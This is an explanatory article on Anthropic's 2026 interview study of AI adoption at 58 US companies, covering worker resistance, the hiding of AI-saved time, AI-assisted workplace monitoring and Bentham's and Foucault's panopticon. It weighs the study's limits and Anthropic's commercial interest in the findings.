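# Anthropic's finding that an AI push by leaders can make workers feel watched

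## The study and how it was done

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies in the United States. It found that employees whose leaders press them to use artificial intelligence (AI) can come to fear for their jobs and feel watched, and that some of them resist. It also found that the uses of AI that companies value most are often accompanied by changes to people's roles and to how the workplace runs.

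Anthropic is an American AI company whose main product is Claude, an AI model that writes text and code and can carry out long tasks for users. Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory wrote the study for the company's economics team, which published it on 23 November 2026. They wanted to know how businesses were adopting AI, what had got in the way, and how employers could reorganize human expertise around increasingly capable models. Every company in the study uses Claude.

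An "AI push" here means any effort by leaders to get employees to use AI, whether through orders, targets, tools or rewards. "Feeling watched" means believing that your employer may be observing your work. Employees can feel watched when their boss collects no data on them, or be unaware that software logs every keystroke.

Cawley's (2026) article for the technology site TechRadar, *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, combines two of the study's findings in its headline. The headline opens with a quotation about moving jobs toward work that AI cannot yet do, followed by the finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. These findings concern different ways of adopting AI, but someone who reads only the headline could conclude that moving people to other tasks is what makes them feel watched.

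A longer account in Chinese, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), from the site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives context for the quotation. It describes the same practice among companies that had reorganized their work. These companies moved employees from tasks that AI could already automate to work for which nobody had previously had time. A project manager at a construction firm, for example, now talks with clients instead of compiling daily reports. On this reading, "the underlying approach" is that of the managers who redesigned those jobs, while the fear of surveillance relates to automation that management designs and hands down to staff.

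### Who took part

The 58 companies range from century-old manufacturers and law firms to start-ups that have relied on AI from the beginning. That range helps show what can happen in different kinds of workplace. The companies are not a cross-section of the economy, though, because the study could not have included any that never adopted AI, tried it and gave up, or chose one of Anthropic's rivals.

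Huxiu describes the interviewees as employees and managers but doesn't say how many there were of each. The balance matters for a finding about feeling watched, because managers can report only what employees seem to feel. Many of the people Huxiu quotes or paraphrases hold senior posts. They include a chief operating officer, a chief technology officer, a chief investment officer, a private equity manager and several other executives, so some of the evidence about what workers do and feel comes from the people they work for. Huxiu also quotes or paraphrases ordinary employees, including a law firm assistant and a quality tester at a chemical plant.

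If each of the 58 companies had at least one interview, only eight interviews remain, so at least 50 companies had exactly one. This also limits the study, because at those companies the researchers could not compare a manager's account of an AI project with a separate interview with someone who had to work with it. The study would rarely include both an executive who thinks a new tool was well received and a clerk at the same company who thinks it was a way of timing her.

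The study's figures also have different bases, which makes them easy to misuse. Many count use cases, each of which is one way that one company uses AI. Huxiu reports that 55 percent of use cases raised the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs, counting only those for which an interviewee said whether and where there was a gain. Huxiu also reports that two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI. Because the 19 percent is a share of use cases and the two-thirds is a share of companies, the two figures don't show that most of the companies that hired less saved nothing by it.

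The share of use cases that cut costs and the share of companies with such a use case can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, ten companies describe twenty use cases, eleven at one company and one at each of the other nine. If only the first company's uses cut costs, then 55 percent of use cases cut costs, at 10 percent of companies. If only the other nine companies' uses cut costs, the share of use cases falls to 45 percent and the share of companies rises to 90 percent.

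The researchers also charted each piece of AI-built software mentioned in the interviews, by its maker's job and its purpose. This chart counts mentions rather than interviewees, so one person who remembers many examples can outweigh several colleagues who built just as much but said less about it.

### Three patterns of adoption

Anthropic sorts what the interviewees described into three patterns: top-down automation, bottom-up experimentation and reorganizing around AI.

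In top-down automation, management picks a task, has a tool designed for it and hands the tool to staff. One company in Huxiu's account introduced an AI tool for approving documents. Its leaders hoped to double reviewers' speed and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90 percent. The tool was capable enough, but managers soon found it hard to persuade people to take on twice the work. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still needed more than ten, and managers began to consider giving out gift cards to speed people up.

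A project like this could make people feel watched, even if nobody set out to watch them. Managers can only know that one reviewer takes two minutes and another takes ten if something records the times. And because the project is meant to reduce the number of reviewers needed, a slow reviewer has good reason to wonder what else the record might be used for.

In bottom-up experimentation, employees find their own uses for AI and build their own tools, which their boss may not know exist. A former airport operations manager made software for tracking vehicles. The quality tester at the chemical plant, who had no programming experience, made a program to monitor filtration rates and learned only from Claude that it was written in a language called Python. The usual difficulty comes after the tool is built. The operations director of a large law firm dropped a plan to build a recruitment dashboard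 with AI after working out that commercial software cost only $30 to $100 a month and that somebody at the firm would have to maintain the home-made version.

Employees' enthusiasm for AI can also burden their colleagues. Interviewees spoke of the "Claude grenade", a long machine-written document that a heavy AI user sends to colleagues, who must then work out what it means. In one case it was seven pages of instructions for the IT department. Such a document takes seconds to send but can take a quarter of an hour to read.

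Reorganizing around AI means changing roles, approvals or teams to fit what AI can do. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester so that one person could take a product through most of its development. Others put one employee in charge of a customer from first contact to later support, work they had split between several sales and service roles.

A single company can show more than one of the three patterns. Some companies had built shared data stores and secure software hosting so that sales and operations staff could query business data and make their own internal tools. Management paid for these systems, and employees decided what to do with them. These cases complicate any simple rule that initiatives cause fear when they come from the top but not when they come from below. Who had the idea probably matters less than what leaders ask of people and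 what they do with the results.

### What the interviews can and cannot show

One well-described case is enough to show that something happens. If an employee at one company says she fears for her job because of an AI project, then AI projects can have that effect, and a larger sample would add nothing on this point.

Interviews are also good at showing how a result came about. One equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the feature because it had no support staff who could help customers in those languages. Usage records would have shown only that people used AI for translation for a while and then stopped, whereas an interviewee could explain why they stopped.

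The interviews cannot establish how common any of this is. If the 58 companies had been a random sample of American companies, the finding that two-thirds of them reduced hiring would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, at the 95 percent confidence level. The real uncertainty is larger because the companies were all customers of one AI vendor, and no formula corrects for the companies that are missing. The study gives good reason to think that some workers feel watched, but it cannot show whether this happens to one worker in fifty or one in two.

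The researchers link fear of surveillance to automation driven by leaders. The link is plausible, but cause is hard to establish because they interviewed employees only once, after AI had arrived. Managers may choose to automate jobs whose output is easy to count, such as document review, and those jobs are also the easiest to monitor. Employees in them might have felt watched before any AI arrived. To separate the effect of the AI push from the effect of the job itself, researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with and without a push, or follow the same employees from before the push until after it.

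A similar problem affects the finding about reorganization. The researchers arranged use cases by value and by how much the organization had changed, and the more valuable ones tended to come with more change. Both ratings rely on what interviewees reported, and an executive who has spent a year merging departments has an obvious reason to say it was worth it. Companies may also have reorganized around uses of AI that had already proved valuable, rather than gaining value from the reorganization.

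People's descriptions of their own AI use can also differ from usage records. Anthropic (2025) used a program based on Claude to interview 1,250 professionals, and compared the answers of the 1,000 from the general workforce with data on how people used the model. Of those interviewees, 65 percent described AI's main role as augmentation (working with a person on a task) and 35 percent as automation (doing the task directly). In the usage data, the split was nearly even, with 47 percent of tasks involving augmentation and 49 percent automation. The gap does not prove that anyone misdescribed their work, because the interviewees and the users in the data were different groups, and users may rework Claude's output after a conversation ends. It is still a reason for caution about figures on value or time saved that are based only on what interviewees say.

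### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells the product that the study is about, and its researchers studied only companies that buy it. The timing also invites suspicion. In October 2026 the Guardian reported that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), and the study came out that November. Investors considering shares in an AI company want to know whether businesses benefit from its product, and the study offers an answer.

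Outside researchers had already raised this objection to an earlier report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which described how the company's hiring had shifted away from junior technical staff as its use of AI grew. The three people who wrote the November study had all worked on that report. Bot Mutiny summarizes the views that several researchers gave the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that the report took the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares". He also pointed out that no outside auditors had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to hand software development to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

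Only some of these criticisms apply to the November study. Baker objected to what Anthropic was doing as an employer, which is no reason to doubt its account of other companies. Posada's point about motive does apply, since investors have at least as much reason to care whether Claude works for paying customers. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University, speaking about the labour market in general, warned of "AI-washing", in which bosses credit AI for layoffs they might have made anyway. His warning applies too, since a manager who tells an interviewer that AI let the company hire fewer people could be doing the same thing, perhaps without realizing it.

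Anthropic has taken some steps to reduce this problem in other research. It released the interview data from its 2025 study, with the participants' consent, so that anyone can check how the company interpreted it. In a separate programme, Anthropic let external partners study how people use Claude and could review their work only for matters such as user privacy, confidential information and accuracy. The partners could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic's own staff carried out the November study.

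But those staff also chose to publish a lot of unflattering material, most of which a marketing department would have cut. According to Huxiu, only 7 percent of the use cases with a stated result benefited employees directly, and just 1 percent gave them more rest. One chief investment officer found that financial forecasts made with AI relied on outdated assumptions. A chief technology officer called Claude a terrible product manager, and one employee compared helping with an automation project to building their own coffin. Some supervisors use AI reports to question workers about a slow hour.

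The commercial objection applies more to some of the study's findings than to others. Anthropic gains little from telling customers that its product can frighten their employees, which makes that finding more believable than it would be if it helped to sell Claude. The finding about reorganization serves Anthropic's interests better, because a company disappointed by AI might decide that it needs to change more of its own structure instead of cancelling its subscription. Companies that have already rebuilt jobs around Claude will also find it harder to stop using it. The finding may still be true, but an employer should look for support from people who do not sell AI before reorganizing departments because of it.

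## Why workers resist AI or hide the time it saves

Employees whose leaders push AI can refuse to use it, comply slowly, use it in secret, or use it openly and show colleagues how. Employees have a different reason for each, though managers may describe the first three as resistance.

Refusing makes sense when a new tool would make the job worse, and it works best when a whole department refuses together. Refusing alone is riskier. Interviewees at five of the 58 companies said their employer had let people go for being unwilling to use AI, according to *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報). Complying slowly is safer, because a manager can't easily tell deliberate delay from care. Secret use lets employees keep the time they save, or the credit for better work. Sharing openly benefits people who want recognition, a better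 job or an end to a tedious task. Huxiu mentions senior engineers at a consultancy who were glad to spend less time checking technical standards, and staff at a food company who thanked an executive because they could finally take a holiday in peace.

Employees also have to guess what their employer will do with the time they save. In *AI's anti-change agents*, an article for the news site Axios, Peck (2026) calls humans a big obstacle to the promised productivity gains from AI. But executives told her that most companies had not figured out what to do after giving workers the tools. Someone at such a company can't know whether a saved hour will mean an easier week, a bigger workload or a smaller team, so some caution is reasonable.

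### Helping to automate your own job

A company that wants to automate an expert's work usually needs the expert's help. The AI model it buys does not come with knowledge of which exceptions matter at that company or which routine-looking cases tend to go wrong, so someone who knows the work has to write the prompts (instructions to the model), design the workflow and judge the output. The person best able to do this may also have the most to lose if the automation succeeds. The employee who compared cooperating to building their own coffin was in this position.

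In *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, a summary of the study for the Pakistani site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) says one effect of top-down automation is resistance from the experts a workflow depends on. These experts could slow a project down without refusing outright, by leaving awkward cases out of the instructions or approving mediocre output. A manager who lacks their knowledge might not notice.

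Timing makes the problem worse, because the company needs the expert less once the tool works. A manager can sincerely promise at the start that nobody will lose their job, but a year later that manager may have left or may face a smaller budget. The expert has to hand over the knowledge before finding out whether the promise will be kept.

Even people who build AI worry about what it will do to their work. The headline of Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* quotes one engineer as saying "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job". Anthropic's engineers told the company's researchers that AI helped them get more done and take on a wider range of tasks, but many also worried about losing their deeper coding skills.

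The engineers who no longer had to check technical standards had less reason to worry, probably because checking was a chore on the side of their main work. The conflict is greatest when AI would take over most of the work someone is paid to do.

### The document-approval tool

The document-approval tool described earlier shows how this can stall a project that works technically. An AI agent checks each application against company policy and passes the result to a human reviewer. Managers hoped the tool would double reviewers' output and cut planned hiring by more than 90 percent.

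Huxiu and the Liberty Times say the company hoped to cut hiring, while Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, a post on his own site, says it did. Both accounts may be true, since a company can remove positions from next year's plan as soon as it launches a tool. If this company did so, the existing reviewers would face the extra cases even if the tool helped less than management expected.

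An invented example shows what these targets could mean for the reviewers. Suppose 100 of them each handle 20 cases a day, and the company expects the daily total to rise from 2,000 to 3,000. At the old pace, it would have to hire 50 more people. If it hires only five, each reviewer must handle nearly 29 cases a day, 43 percent more than before. If everyone reaches the target of 40 cases a day, 75 reviewers can do all the work, and the company no longer needs 25 of its current reviewers. At that pace, it would need all 100 only if the daily total doubled to 4,000.

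In seven hours of uninterrupted reviewing, someone who spends two minutes on each case can finish 210 cases, while someone who spends ten minutes can finish 42. The fastest reviewers had shown that the target was within reach, but they had also given their colleagues a reason not to match their speed. Once management knows that a review can take two minutes, it may start to expect that from everyone. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because good performance today becomes the minimum tomorrow.

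The gift cards managers considered would be a small reward for a permanent increase in workload. Even $100 a month would come to about 60 cents per hour worked, and it would not reduce the risk that faster reviewing makes some reviewers unnecessary.

Some reviewers took ten minutes for reasons other than protest. They may have had harder cases, or they may have checked the original documents instead of trusting the agent's analysis. Management would need error rates as well as times to know who was doing the job better.

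### Tools that employees reject or ignore

Resistance ended an AI project at one law firm. The Liberty Times describes a senior software developer at the firm who had already automated the mailroom. The firm then asked for a system to check for conflicts of interest, which arise when a law firm's duties to one client clash with its duties to another. The developer built an AI agent in less than a week. Lawyers could ask for a check in ordinary language, and the agent would run the necessary software.

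But the new process also moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who ran conflict checks. Those staff objected, and the firm shelved the agent and went back to the old process. They were complaining about getting the lawyers' hard cases, and could have made the same complaint about a paper form that reassigned the work. Their resistance was useful to management because it revealed a bad division of work, which the firm might have fixed without abandoning the agent.

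Other tools go unused. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), an article on a Czech site, mentions a law firm whose centrally built automations became "zombie" apps that the intended users hardly touched. Another company had an internal chatbot that employees considered very basic and that received poor updates and no funding. People who ignore a weak tool may be happy to use a good one.

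Employees may also reasonably conclude that sharing a good idea isn't worth the effort when they see one go unused. An accountant used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' contributions to 401(k) plans, a common type of American retirement account, reach the right investment funds. The job could take 80 hours and involved comparing records from dozens of systems and service providers. Colleagues praised the prototype, but the company still needed an outside contractor to build the finished version, and months later nobody was using it.

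### How often resistance came up

According to AI Founders, the technology site The Decoder tallied the obstacles in one of Anthropic's charts. The most common was too much AI output to review, with 49 mentions, followed by employee resistance with 43 and the need for expert review and testing with 42. Sceptical customers had 13 mentions and regulation had four.

This chart, like the one of AI-built software, counts mentions. Employee resistance was mentioned at 43 of the 58 companies, but employees did not necessarily resist at all of them. A couple of talkative people could change the order of the top three, but they could not bring regulation close to them.

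The categories probably also overlap. AI Founders reports that some of the resistance came from reviewers who objected to a heavier load, and calls their reaction rational. A manager could describe this as employee resistance, and a reviewer as too much to review. The tally therefore can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of extra work.

### Do the job figures justify the fear?

The accounts in Neely, Huxiu and the Liberty Times together give these counts for the 58 companies:

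| What companies did | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| Hired less because of AI | about two-thirds, or roughly 39 |
| Hired more because of AI | 10 |
| Cut outsourcing contracts | 9 |
| Dismissed people who refused to use AI | 5 |
| Eliminated jobs through automation, with layoffs | 2 |

Most of the companies that hired less were growing without adding the staff they would once have needed. Neely writes that about a third of the reductions came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. The ten companies that hired more did so mainly to roll out AI tools.

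These numbers are fairly reassuring for someone with a permanent job who expects to lose it soon. Only two companies had laid people off because of automation. More had dismissed people for refusing to use AI, so refusing may be a poor way to protect a job. But the counts don't include how many people each company dismissed, and two large layoffs could affect more people than five individual dismissals.

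The layoff count may also be too low. People who had lost their jobs were no longer at the companies to be interviewed, and managers may prefer to talk about growth, although anonymity should have made it easier to be frank. More importantly, the count covers only layoffs that had already happened. The employee who spoke of a coffin was worried about what would follow once the project succeeded, and the document reviewers would have had the same worry.

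Reduced hiring can hurt people who keep their jobs. An employee has less power to ask for a raise when few other companies are recruiting, and may have to take on the work of a colleague who isn't replaced. Some start-ups already hire far fewer people than they would without AI. Six estimated that they would otherwise need four times as many employees on average, and the chief operating officer of one start-up spent 90 percent of its operating budget on AI tokens (the units in which companies pay for AI use) and 10 percent on people. Some of these start-ups might have stayed smaller or never opened without AI, so the estimates don't mean that AI destroyed three-quarters of their jobs.

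The evidence of harm is stronger for contractors and people looking for their first job. One financial company cut more than 100 overseas contractors in data and software work. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. A Stanford University study, reported by Fortune (2025), also found that employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to that of other workers. Most of the gap came from weaker hiring, according to Neely, and the Stanford researchers left open how much of it AI had caused. Bot Mutiny reports that entry-level technical hires at Anthropic fell from nearly 30 percent to 9 percent after March 2025.

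The workers whose fears are best supported by evidence have little influence over whether an AI project succeeds. The experts whose help a company needs have faced fewer layoffs so far, but they can still withhold that help.

### Who gets the saved time?

Some employees use AI willingly but keep quiet about what it does for them. Huxiu describes Mark, a paralegal who thought he was about to lose his job when two of his law firm's equity partners called him in to talk about his use of AI. The partners wanted to know how he wrote his prompts, because the letters he had drafted with AI were better than his colleagues'. Mark didn't want to tell them because he regarded his method as a trade secret.

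An executive found that staff were unwilling to say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week it saved walking the dog. A private equity manager suspected that some employees at a portfolio company were basically working half days. Both accounts come from the employer's side.

Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week, and both the employer and the employee have a claim to it. The employer pays for the week and perhaps for the AI. But the employee may have worked out how to save the time, and may still deliver everything the employer asked for. The employee's claim is stronger in a job that pays for results than in one that pays for hours. It is weaker still where a firm bills clients by the hour, because a client could be billed for the employee's free time.

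Savings like these are easy to hide because managers often remember how long a task used to take but don't know how long it takes now. Of the about 100 pieces of AI-built software that the study's researchers could categorize, 80 percent automated work that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or drafting meeting notes, according to Faisal.

Employees also have reason to expect that their employer will take most of the gain. While 55 percent of use cases raised output and 19 percent cut costs, only 7 percent directly benefited employees, and 6 of those 7 percentage points came from less tedious or more pleasant work, not from more rest. AI Founders, again drawing on The Decoder, reports that about 19 percent have brought no business value so far, including roughly 5 percentage points in which checking the output used up the time saved. It does not mention the 19 percent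 that cut costs, but the two figures are probably separate results, because counting them separately brings the four shares to exactly 100 percent.

That total also suggests that the researchers put each use case in only one category. If so, a tool that both raised output and spared an employee tedious work would count only once, perhaps under output. Managers may also have thought first of the company's gains. Benefits to employees were therefore probably more common than the 7 percent figure suggests, although the 1 percent for extra rest still fits what the dog walkers seem to have expected.

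### Secrecy and stigma

Employees may also hide their AI use because of what colleagues would think. In Anthropic's December 2025 interviews with 1,250 professionals, 69 percent of the general workforce group mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, and told nobody about their own process. Colleagues told a salesperson that they thought slightly less of people who sent them AI-written emails. Among the 125 creative professionals, 70 percent mentioned trying to manage their peers' judgement.

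The 69 percent figure counts interviewees who mentioned stigma, which is different from hiding AI use. The interviewees all had another main job, but they came from crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, so they may have been more comfortable with technology than most workers. The interviews lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and an AI tool helped count the themes.

In the interviews, the fact-checker kept quiet about using AI to avoid a colleague's disapproval, a motive that has little to do with employers taking the saved time. Mark and the dog walkers, by contrast, had something to gain from secrecy. A bonus for sharing prompts might tempt the dog walkers, but it could make things worse for the fact-checker by drawing attention to their AI use.

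The same interviews help explain how employees can like AI and still distrust an AI push. In the general workforce group, 86 percent said AI saved them time and 65 percent were satisfied with its role in their work. But 55 percent expressed anxiety about its effect on their future, while 41 percent felt secure. Saving time on a task also doesn't necessarily give workers more free time, since an employer can fill the gap with another task. That may partly explain why so many people in 2025 said AI saved them time, while so few use cases in the 2026 study gave anyone more rest.

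### When hiding is rational

Huxiu argues that people will naturally hide their methods if sharing them brings more work or the loss of their job. Suppose, for example, that AI saves an employee ten hours a week and she values each free hour at $20. Hiding the saving is worth $200 a week to her, or $10,000 over a 50-week year. If she tells her boss and gets ten more hours of work a week, she would need at least $10,000 a year to make up for it, plus something for any added risk to her job.

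Suppose a worker gains $10,000 a year by hiding the time AI saves her, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that her boss will find out and fire her, which would cost her $50,000. That risk has an expected cost of $5,000 a year, so hiding is worth only $5,000. If her boss lets her keep half the saved time when she is open about it, openness is also worth $5,000. A modest bonus or a little less stress would then make openness the better choice.

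Employees may hide their AI use, or the time it saves, partly because they overestimate the danger. Mark expected to be punished but found that he was admired. Employees may also overestimate how well they hide these things. The partners knew that Mark used AI, and the executive knew about the dogs. Company AI accounts can also leave usage records.

Hiding saved time is also less attractive when coworkers reveal theirs. If one employee tells management that a weekly report now takes 20 minutes, her colleagues can no longer pretend it takes a day. She may get a promotion for speaking first, while they get a tighter schedule. But if nobody speaks, each employee has to work out alone what a colleague could have explained in five minutes, so staying quiet can be rational for each of them and still leave the group worse off.

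Mark's case also shows that reassurance is sometimes not enough to get workers to share what they know. He kept his method to himself even after he learned that his job was safe, because it made his work better than his colleagues'. If a firm rewards people only for outperforming one another, anyone who teaches a colleague gives away an advantage. To get Mark to share his prompts, a firm would have to make teaching worth more to him than staying ahead.

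The obvious offer is to let the dog walkers keep a fixed share of the time they save. The employer would get five of the ten hours instead of none, and would learn which tasks AI can speed up. But if the employer asked for the other five hours the following year, the ratchet effect would return.

Experts who fear building their own replacement need job protection more than free time. Most of the companies that hired less did so without layoffs, so many of them could promise in writing not to dismiss anyone because of a tool that person helped to build. Companies that planned to shrink only through resignations would give up little by making this promise. It would not help applicants who never get an interview, and employees would still have to believe that the company would keep it in a bad year.

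Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own workforce suggests that technology companies give workers shares, according to Bot Mutiny. Shares let employees profit when AI makes the company more valuable, which may matter a lot at a fast-growing start-up. They are a weaker reason to review documents faster. If 1,000 employees own a company equally, a reviewer who adds $50,000 to its value by doubling her output gets $50 of it.

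## Being monitored and feeling monitored

Employees who hide the time AI saves them rely on their employer not being able to see it. Monitoring is the collection of information about an employee's work or behaviour for the employer. It determines whether the employer can see the saved time, but employees' sense of being watched depends on what they believe about the monitoring.

Sometimes workers who feel monitored are in fact being monitored. In late 2025 Brad Salomons took online gig work training AI models, and the company made him install software that tracked his time and scored his productivity. Salomons (2026) writes in *digital boss*, a series of posts on his blog, that the software treated mouse movement as work. If his score fell below 65 percent, he risked being put on a list of people with restricted access to tasks. He began sliding his mouse around the desk while he read and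 stopped taking tasks with long texts or videos.

People can also worry that their employer is watching them even when there is little or no monitoring. Mark, the paralegal, feared for his job when his firm's partners asked about his use of AI, but nothing in Huxiu's account suggests that the firm had tracked it.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a clerk has used a document system for years without knowing that it records when she opens and closes each file. Then a new manager turns those times into a ranking and shows it to the team. The clerk may feel watched from then on, although the system collects the same data as before. An employer can therefore reassure its staff while still collecting data, and stopping won't reassure anyone who doesn't hear about it.

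### What the study reports, and who is speaking

Ragnar Heil runs workshops on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Heil (2026), in *Can My Boss See This?*, quotes several of the passages on monitoring from Anthropic's study and gives the jobs of the people quoted.

An operations supervisor told the researchers how he used AI to monitor his 12-person team, which extracts information from documents. He started each day with an AI report that gave each member's error rate and how much work they had completed. If someone had slowed down, he could ask them, "Okay, what happened this hour?" Huxiu describes this questioning as happening in real time, but a report he reads in the morning presumably covers the day before.

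At another firm, an AI agent scored transcripts of customer-service conversations on dozens of aspects of performance and sent the results to a dashboard that managers watched. This description comes from the researchers, and Heil quotes nobody from the firm. The scores came from a two-year-old model, and managers weren't taking them seriously.

Executives liked the prospect of more accurate feedback but also saw a risk of workplace surveillance. The researchers illustrate this with the phrase "panopticon effect", which came from a single executive.

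An engineering executive said that you want your manager to be able to follow what you do, but that nowadays you want it to be "legible to the agents your manager uses". Huxiu's Chinese version presents this as a requirement for employees. The English is milder, because "you want to" often introduces advice, and the remark could be a tip for getting noticed as easily as a complaint about surveillance.

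Not all the monitoring that the researchers heard about involved Claude, and it appeared to comply with Anthropic's rule that employers must disclose it.

### Does any monitored employee describe the feeling?

Heil's and Huxiu's accounts quote only supervisors and executives about the monitoring. Nobody on the document team or in the customer-service department says what it was like. The engineering executive comes closest to speaking as someone being monitored, since executives usually have a boss too, but that remark is about what people in general should do.

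The evidence on fear for jobs is more direct because it comes from workers describing their own fears. One is the employee who spoke of building a coffin. Huxiu opens with another, an operations manager who woke at three in the morning worrying about her career. She asked Claude how to stand out so that AI couldn't take over all of her work.

The executive who mentioned a panopticon effect may have seen a team become more cautious, or may have been imagining what a new tool could do to one. The researchers mention the phrase as part of a risk that executives saw, so it is probably closer to a worry than an observation. Managers can also underestimate or overestimate how much their staff mind being monitored. Staff who resent a dashboard have good reason not to tell the manager who reads it, while a manager who would hate to have an agent grade every conversation may assume that everyone else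 does. The claim in Cawley's headline, that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched, is therefore better supported as a report of what managers expect than of what workers feel.

Some workers outside the study do object. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses AI built on OpenAI's technology to analyse customer calls and score staff against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026). Employees and unions have raised concerns about intensive surveillance. The system closely resembles the customer-service dashboard in Anthropic's study, so it is more likely that some of the workers monitored through that dashboard felt the same way.

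But these cases show that close monitoring can bother workers, which is slightly different from showing that pressure to use AI does. Salomons was helping to train AI, but he complained about crude software that followed his mouse. The objection at Co-op is to an AI system that grades people, and it would make just as much sense if nobody had ever asked them to use AI themselves.

### Bentham's prison and Foucault's use of it

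The executive's phrase goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who designed a prison called the Panopticon in the late eighteenth century. In his design, a ring of cells surrounds a central tower. A guard in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see whether anyone is in the tower. Bentham took the idea from his brother Samuel, who had wanted a building in which he could supervise workers.

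The design lets a prison use fewer guards. Prisoners can't tell when the guard is looking, so a guard who looks occasionally can have almost the same effect as one who watches constantly. If prisoners could tell, they would only have to behave at those times, and the prison would need someone on watch all day.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the Panopticon famous again in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), where he examined how this uncertainty affects the prisoner. In a passage that Heil quotes, Foucault wrote that such surveillance can be "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its ...". A prisoner who knows he is visible starts to enforce the rules on himself, and so becomes "the principle of his own subjection". This self-policing by people who know they might be watched at any moment is called the panopticon effect.

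Heil sees the same thing beginning in his workshops, where people learning to use Copilot keep asking him, "Can my boss see this?" He says they are rarely trying to hide anything dishonest. He often answers that it depends, or that some of it is visible only to an administrator. He argues that being unsure whether someone will open a report is enough to cause the effect. People may then choose safer prompts, try fewer things and keep the messier parts of their work off the record. He admits that he can't know what every participant is thinking. The question shows that people are uncertain, but he would need to compare their prompts before and after they heard the answer to know whether it changed what they did.

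The comparison with a prison is weaker in other respects. An employee can resign, though this difference matters less when few other employers are hiring. Employees can also talk to one another and join a union, whereas Bentham's early plans kept prisoners apart.

Knowing the monitoring rules helps employees less than one might expect, because the effect Foucault describes depends on the prisoner knowing that he is visible. A notice that managers may read any AI conversation at any time would closely recreate Bentham's prison, where inmates cannot tell when they are being watched. Most of that uncertainty would go away if the notice said that managers see only monthly totals for each department.

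Letting employees see their data makes a bigger difference. Foucault describes the prisoner as "the object of information, never a subject in communication", and Heil makes this his test for a dashboard. A dashboard easily passes if an employee can open her own scores and dispute them. Even the supervisor's question about a slow hour gives her a chance to explain that the scanner broke, though she may still dislike having to account for the hour.

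The supervisor's report also differs from the Panopticon in that it can cover every hour of work. Twelve people working eight hours each do 96 hours of work a day, far more than one person could observe, but software can record all of it. If the team members know about the report, they don't have to guess whether they are being watched. They are more like factory workers with a time clock than Bentham's prisoners. The people in Heil's workshops, who don't know who can see what, are a better example of the panopticon effect than the supervisor's team.

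Salomons' case falls somewhere in between. He policed his own behaviour constantly, but he knew that the software was always running and roughly how it worked. He was satisfying a known but bad measure.

### Making work legible to AI agents

The engineering executive's remark suggests that if a manager relies on AI agents to summarize what a team has done, work the agents can't find may not count, whether or not anyone suspects they are being watched.

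Agents can read chat messages, tickets and clearly titled documents more easily than they can pick up a conversation in a corridor. An engineer who spends a morning talking a colleague out of a bad design leaves almost no record, while an engineer who closes six small tickets leaves a record of each. A good manager who heard the conversation might value it more than the tickets, but a manager who reads only the agent's summary might never learn that it took place.

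Staff are under growing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information, according to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026). Companies have reasons for this other than assessing staff. For example, an AI agent can answer a new employee's question about an old decision only if somebody wrote the decision down. At Anthropic, agents take part in chats on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and schedule meetings, as Wilmers and colleagues describe. Employees may write such records to help their colleagues, but a manager can later use them to assess whoever wrote them, and the writers may not find out until it happens.

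Monitoring can also help employees who do good work but dislike self-promotion, because an agent that reads everything may give them more credit than a manager who remembers whoever spoke last. The danger is that people will start choosing work for the record it leaves. Salomons did this when he turned down tasks that required reading, because he knew they would hurt his score however well he did them.

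### From an AI push to feeling watched

Anthropic's researchers link surveillance to AI projects that come from the top. An argument for why an AI push would make employees feel watched could go like this:

1. Leaders who push AI want proof that it is producing results.
2. AI makes detailed measurement of work cheap.
3. Employees know or suspect that their employer is measuring their work.
4. So they feel watched.

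Some leaders don't follow up closely enough to want proof. Executives told Peck that most companies haven't decided what to do once workers have AI, and a company that doesn't know what AI is for can't easily check whether it is working. AI Founders described the law firm's unused "zombie" apps, which look like the product of a push without close follow-up. If anyone had been checking each person's use and acting on it, the apps would probably not have stayed idle for long. This push gave the employees few reasons to feel watched, though they may have had others.

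Leaders who do want proof that an AI tool helps may not need data on individuals. For a 12-person team, a company can compare the team's output and errors before and after the tool arrived. Figures for each person instead show who is doing well. Leaders may become interested in that once the figures are available, but wanting to justify an AI budget doesn't explain their interest.

The claim about cost is much stronger. If 50 customer-service workers each handle 40 conversations a day, they produce 2,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, reading and grading them all would take about 167 hours a day, the full-time work of about 21 people. Few companies would pay for that, so most managers would read only a small sample. If an AI model could grade a transcript for one cent, grading all of them would cost $20 a day.

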